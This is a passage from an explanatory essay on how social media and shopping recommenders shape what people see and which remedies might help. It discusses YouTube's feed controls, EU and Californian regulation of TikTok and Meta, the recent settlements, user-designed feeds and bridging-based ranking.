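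Other companies also limit what the agent can find. *Meta Muse partners with Shopify, gets blocked by Amazon* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Amazon blocks Muse, while every shop that uses Shopify's software is open to it. *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It* (Manic, 2026) reports that Walmart decides which products Muse can choose from, and that neither shoppers nor sellers can see how it ranks them. A woman who asks Muse for a kettle may therefore get what Meta selects from the products Walmart has already selected, with each company serving its own interests.

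Meta gives users a full record of what its agent Muse has done. Someone buying a kettle could use the record to check which shops Muse visited and what it paid. She would have to look for herself to learn whether a shop Muse hadn't visited had a better kettle.

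## Do settings, defaults and laws give the decision back to users?

A user with a record of an agent's purchases still has to check it for problems. Similarly, many remedies for feeds help only people who know about a setting and bother to use it. Others apply to everyone who doesn't opt out, or require the company to act regardless of what its users do.

| Remedy | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
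| Off switch | A setting that stops autoplay | Many people never find it |
| Protective default | No personalised feed for under-18s unless a parent agrees | Some people lose a feature they like |
| Feed designed by users or outsiders | A user describes the posts she wants | It takes effort |
| Duty on the platform | The company must check whether its feed does harm | Users have to trust a regulator |

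An off switch is the easiest remedy for defenders of recommenders to accept, since it lets dissatisfied users leave the ranked feed while everyone else keeps it. People who think feeds misread their users have more reason to want feeds that users design. If the feed has changed what someone wants, a switch is little help because she will see no reason to use it. Addressing that problem requires a duty on the platform, which can compare millions of users, while each user sees only her own feed. A switch also won't satisfy people who object to a company's unchecked power if the company can remove it at any time.

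### Whether the buttons work

In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023), Liu, Wu and Resnick surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube. Forty-four per cent did not know the site had a "Not interested" button. Of those who knew, 83 per cent had used it, or a little under half of all respondents.

The researchers also tested the button with automated accounts. Each account watched many videos on one topic, then repeatedly used a single control to get rid of similar recommendations. "Not interested" worked best, removing an average of 88 per cent of them from the home page. None of the controls had much effect on the recommendations that appear beside a video.

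Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, got much worse results with real people. For *Does This Button Work?* (2022), 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting videos. Depending on the volunteer's group, pressing it sent YouTube the signal from one of the site's own controls or sent nothing. Mozilla measured how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones. Compared with sending nothing, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 per cent of these recommendations, deleting the video from the watch history 29 per cent, "Dislike" 12 per cent and "Not interested" 11 per cent. YouTube said its controls deliberately do not block whole topics, because that could create echo chambers.

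Both results could be right. The automated accounts only pressed one button, over and over. A real person presses it occasionally and may then watch something similar. That gives the software conflicting evidence, so occasional presses probably have little effect.

Switching to a chronological feed changes far more of what a person sees, and about a quarter of the people in the X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues had done so. But switching off X's algorithm did not undo its effect on opinions, probably because people kept following the accounts it had led them to. The evidence for time limits is better, but Allcott and colleagues guided people through setting theirs up. Fewer people would probably use the same tool if a company put it three menus deep.

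### Training a feed by behaving differently

Many people try to control their feeds without using the settings. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues told people using a music player different things about how it chose songs. Those told that it relied mainly on likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as those told that it relied on listening time. Nearly half of the participants said they also behaved strategically on real platforms. Some ignored things they liked to avoid being shown too much of the same.

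This gives users some influence, but it makes their behaviour even harder to interpret. A man who skips a song he loves looks the same as one who skips it because he hates it, much as Sen's polite guest seemed not to want the last apple. He also has to think about the software instead of the music.

Some people act to change what others see. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had interacted with posts, or avoided doing so, to influence other people's feeds. In their mathematical model, a recommender that learns only the strongest patterns in people's ratings may miss a small group's tastes altogether. If enough mainstream users rate one of the group's favourites highly, the pattern becomes strong enough for the system to learn. But if they overdo it, the system will misclassify them as members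 of the group.

Fedorova and colleagues simulated this with records from Goodreads, a site where readers list and rate books. When 80 per cent of the readers who mainly liked the 30 most popular books also boosted ten niche books and their authors, recommendations for the niche readers improved and overall accuracy hardly changed. But few real campaigns could recruit that large a share of mainstream readers. The model also suggests that such protests can help the platform they target, because the extra activity counts as engagement.

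A user might also protect her own views by clicking less. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models a user who reduces her chance of clicking whenever her opinion has moved too far from where it started. For example, if she starts by clicking on 80 per cent of recommendations and halves that rate each time, she clicks on 10 per cent after three reductions. If what she sees stays far enough from her original views, she eventually clicks on almost nothing.

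So the method works largely because she gives up the recommender. She also has to notice that her opinion has changed, which critics such as Elster think people fail to do. And her friends may keep clicking and then influence her in conversation.

### A feed without profiling

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender that does not use profiling. Profiling means analysing personal data to predict things such as someone's interests or behaviour. On TikTok, users who choose this version see videos that are popular where they live and around the world.

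This option removes personal targeting but keeps a kind of engagement ranking, since a video is popular because other people engaged with it. Early luck may help decide which videos become popular, as it did with the songs in Music Lab. A woman with unusual tastes might find the popular feed useless and go back to the profiled one. Her return would show that she prefers it to the only alternative offered, but not that she endorses it.

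Companies can also make the choice tiresome by undoing it. In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to stop returning Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram to a profiled feed after they had chosen one without profiling. Meta said it would appeal.

The Act also puts duties directly on the largest platforms. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that Article 34 requires them to assess whether the design of their recommenders creates or worsens serious risks, and Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks effectively. Users benefit equally from these duties whether or not they ever open the settings.

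### TikTok's "rabbit holes"

The European Commission, which enforces these duties, issued three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok in 2026. In February it objected to the app's addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay and its highly personalised recommender. TikTok called those findings false and without merit, and said it would challenge them. In July the Commission criticised the protections on minors' accounts.

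On 6 November the European Commission turned to how TikTok ranks videos. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* says that the more someone interacts with one kind of video, the more of that kind TikTok recommends. This can harm people when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials believed this was the first enforcement action anywhere to directly challenge a major platform's engagement-based recommender.

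Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules. One "what I eat in a day" video is usually harmless, but hundreds in a row may not be, so removing individual videos would not solve the problem.

The Commission also concluded that TikTok's own remedies do not work. Refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. TikTok's "dispersion" software, which is meant to break up runs of similar videos, is ineffective. The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users say they want instead of signals such as how long they watch.

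TikTok can still contest the findings, but if the Commission confirms them, it could be fined up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue. The Commission has kept its testing methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them, which also means outsiders can't check how quickly the button stops working.

TikTok's published evidence does little to settle the question. Isola points out that TikTok's 2025 risk report does not state how much repetition the dispersion software allows. TikTok supports its risk rating with figures on videos it removed, but dispersion applies to videos it leaves up, so the figures cannot show whether someone is still getting a fifth video on the same theme. TikTok also measures its user tools by how many people adopt them, without showing whether they help.

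According to an internal review reported by Bloomberg, TikTok kept about 10 per cent of its users in a control group that did not receive design changes meant to reduce repeated exposure. The group included Chase Nasca, who died by suicide at 16, in February 2022, after TikTok had shown him many videos about sadness and suicide. Nobody can know whether the changes would have saved him. Comparing a control group with other users can show whether a safeguard works, but users and regulators can't learn from the results if the company keeps them private.

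Relying on users' explicit requests would address the complaint that watch time is a poor guide to what people want. But it would not always prevent a rabbit hole, because an unhappy teenager may ask for sad videos. The Commission has also proposed the KIDS Act, which would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement to recommend content to children.

### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission published a proposed consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on it, and the rules would apply 12 months after the Act came into force, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The Commission could fine companies up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover for some breaches.

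The proposed EU Digital Fairness Act would ban manipulative interface design by any business that deals with consumers online, not just platforms. It lists ten practices that would always be illegal, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) notes that the proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. A company could therefore break the rules by unfairly keeping someone scrolling, even if they bought nothing.

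Article 17 mostly requires companies to let people turn off features that can encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks that reward daily visits, and some interactions with AI. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, reports that the Commission considered having such features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because of concerns about disrupting businesses and consumers' experience.

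There is a reasonable case for letting users turn features off themselves. Someone who likes songs to play one after another while she cooks should not have to turn on autoplay. In early 2025, Maria-Myrto Kanellopoulou, who heads the Commission's consumer law unit, described the aim as giving users "more effective control", in remarks excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Switching a feature off for every adult because some overuse it would also be open to Sunstein's charge of paternalism.

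Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, replies that the proposal leaves people to protect themselves from features that companies design and test to keep them online. It could repeat the problem with cookie banners, where companies made refusing so tedious that people came to resent the privacy rules behind them. A company accused of manipulation might also cite the off switch as a defence.

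Defaults matter because many people leave settings alone. Suppose 60 of 100 users would want autoplay off if they thought about it, 40 would want it on, and one in five ever changes a setting. If autoplay starts on, 12 people turn it off and 48 keep a setting they would reject. If it starts off, 8 turn it on and 32 go without a feature they would want. The company also has a reason to tell those 32 about autoplay, but none to remind the 48 how to turn it off.

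A default of on could be better if the numbers were different. In the Commission's consultation, 58 per cent of those who supported EU action on addictive design wanted people to have to opt in. This is weak evidence of public opinion, because respondents chose to take part and the figure leaves out those who opposed action.

The proposal also contains rules for AI agents that act on people's behalf. Sibony and colleagues list these rules among the parts that need closer study before anyone can judge how well they protect consumers. An off switch would do little for a woman whose agent favors shops that pay its maker a fee, because she wants to keep using the agent and have it act in her interest.

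### California's law and the feed as a "mirror"

California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976) bars platforms from giving minors feeds based on their past behaviour unless a parent gives verifiable consent. It also limits a minor's default feed to one hour a day. By 2027 platforms must assess whether each user is a minor.

Meta, TikTok and YouTube argued that choosing what goes into a feed is speech protected by the First Amendment to the US constitution. On 5 August 2026 Judge Edward Davila refused to block the law while the case continues. According to Stanciuc, he accepted that moderating content can express a view, since a platform that bans posts about self-harm is making a moral judgement. But a platform recommends cat videos because its software predicts that the user will watch them, so the feed reflects her perceived interests and doesn't convey a message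 from the company.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court protected platforms' moderation choices but left open whether that protection covers feeds that respond solely to users' behaviour. Davila's ruling addresses that question. He refused again later in August, when the companies sought to pause the law, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. The companies took the case to an appeals court, and MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026) reports that California was still defending the law there in October.

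Some feeds probably don't just mirror what users want. X chooses how much more a reply counts than a like, and Facebook said it chose its 2018 formula to bring friends and family together, which sounds like an opinion about what is worth seeing. Stressing such choices strengthens the companies' claim that their feeds are speech, but makes it harder for them to say that they only give people what they want.

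### Limits on time that leave the ranking alone

A day after Davila's ruling, New Mexico judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million for harm to young people's mental health. According to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026), he compared its platforms to factories and the harm to pollution. He also told Meta to limit under-18s to 90 hours a month, hide the number of likes and show warnings. The order applies only in New Mexico and sets no deadline. Meta said it would appeal.

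Ninety hours a month is three hours a day, so the limit would affect only heavy users. The judge left autoplay, infinite scroll and recommendations alone because other platforms use them too, and restricting only Meta would put it at a disadvantage. The judge compared Meta to a factory that has to pay for the clean-up but can keep its machines. *Meta Pays 567 Million Dollars* (rawveg, 2026) quotes a paragraph of the order that expressly grants no relief concerning the design of Meta's algorithms.

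On 26 August Meta settled with 47 states and several territories for up to $17.1 billion, without admitting wrongdoing, and a federal judge approved the deal the same day. Texas settled separately for $1 billion, while Florida and New Mexico stayed out (Keller, 2026, *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*).

Under a settlement in a child safety trial, Meta must block teenagers' access from midnight to 6 am unless a parent lifts the block. It must also limit their daily time and, according to Deseret News (2026), silence notifications overnight and during school hours. Meta will let them choose a chronological feed and turn off autoplay, but 5Rights complains in *Meta settles in landmark child safety trial* that both remain optional. In *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, Bansal and Hendrix (2026) quote a Stanford researcher who objects that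 the settlement leaves infinite scroll untouched.

| Measure | Effect on ranking | Effect on time or notifications | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act's feed option | Removes profiling if the user chooses | None | In force |
| November findings on TikTok | Would give more weight to what users ask for | None | Preliminary |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 | Little, as it mainly targets features such as autoplay | Off switch | Proposal |
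| SB 976 | Removes personalisation for minors by default | One hour a day by default | Under appeal |
| New Mexico order | None | 90 hours a month for minors | Meta says it will appeal |
| Meta settlement | Chronological feed if the teenager chooses | Night block, daily limit and silent notifications by default | Agreed |

Time limits that apply to everyone can still make logging off easier than an individual off switch does, because a student who logs off at midnight misses less if her friends have to log off too. Many of the students Bursztyn and colleagues studied would have paid for a shutdown that covered everyone.

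But the friends could move to another app, as people with time limits did to some extent in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues. The settlement partly accounts for this by making about $5 billion of the money depend on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar terms. If they do, Meta would extend its night block to nine hours and cut daily use to one hour per app.

Keller has found no precedent for a company paying state officials to impose rules on its competitors. TikTok has since made a similar deal with Alabama, which gets $116.2 million now and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle. Keller considers TikTok's promises weaker than Meta's. A broader objection is that officials can use private deals to get changes that the First Amendment might stop them from requiring by law, and that the users affected, including children, have no chance to challenge those changes.

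Outsiders will also find it hard to tell whether the Meta settlement works. An independent auditor will have access to the company's data, but an expert quoted by Bansal and Hendrix expects that the states will have to keep the auditor's reports confidential. Meta still faces other cases. CNA's *US court rules Meta, other tech firms must face thousands of lawsuits* (2026) reports that earlier in August a US court allowed thousands of lawsuits over social media addiction to go ahead.

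### Feeds that users or outsiders design

On Bluesky, anyone can create a feed that other users can subscribe to. A birdwatcher can look at a feed of bird photographs in the morning and switch to a news feed at lunch. Large platforms have begun to offer more limited control. Since December 2025, Instagram has let American users see the topics it has inferred they like in Reels and type in what they want more or less of.

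People tend to like feeds built from what they ask for, especially if researchers interview them instead of giving them a settings form. One drawback, which Milli and colleagues found, is that such feeds may contain fewer posts by political opponents.

Controlling a feed also takes effort. In *Bonsai* (2025), El Malki and colleagues tested a tool that let 15 Bluesky users describe the feeds they wanted in ordinary language. It helped them find new posts and filter out irrelevant or toxic ones, but took more work than they were used to. People use recommenders largely to avoid such work. A good compromise might be to ask users a few questions, give them feeds based on their answers, and check every few months whether they still want those feeds.

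Outside organisations could rank a user's feed for her. The browser extension in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues re-ranked X without the company's help, and a newspaper, charity or church could offer a similar service. This would weaken the platform's control, because a user who disliked one organisation's ranking could switch to another without losing her friends on the platform. But the organisation would need access to her feed, which includes posts her friends may have meant only for people they know. It would also need money, and if it earned that money from advertising, it would have the same reason as the platform to keep her scrolling.

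### Ranking for agreement across groups

Another proposal, often called bridging, favours posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. Suppose 80 left-wing and 20 right-wing readers rate two posts. The first is liked by 90 per cent of the left and 10 per cent of the right, or 74 readers in all. The second is liked by 65 per cent of each side, or 65 readers. The first post ranks higher by total likes, but the second ranks higher if the two sides count equally, with an average of 65 per cent against 50.

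X uses a version of this idea in Community Notes, where volunteers write corrections to misleading posts and rate one another's notes. The software learns each rater's leaning from past ratings, and explains each new rating roughly like this:

$$\text{rating} = \text{average} + \text{rater's generosity} + \text{note's helpfulness} + (\text{rater's leaning} \times \text{note's leaning})$$

The last term accounts for people who like a note because it suits their side. X shows a note only if its helpfulness is still high after allowing for that. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) estimated that attaching a note cut later reposts by almost half, but cut reposts over a post's whole life by only just over a tenth, because most sharing had happened before the note appeared.

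Ranking a whole feed is harder than choosing corrections. The largest test of the broader idea is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, in which Jonathan Stray and colleagues gave more than 9,000 people on Facebook, X and Reddit one of five alternative rankings, or left their feeds unchanged, for six months around the 2024 US election. On average, the alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations, about as much as it has grown each year in recent decades. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit and slightly more on X, so changing the ranking need not reduce a company's engagement much.

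Bridging mainly addresses the complaint that feeds harm society, including people who never use them. It does not give the decision back to users, who may not want to see what the other side likes. It can also work against small groups. If a town's few wheelchair users complain about a broken lift at the station, their post may interest neither the left nor the right, and a feed that rewards broad agreement could bury it. On most platforms, the company would decide which divisions the feed should bridge.
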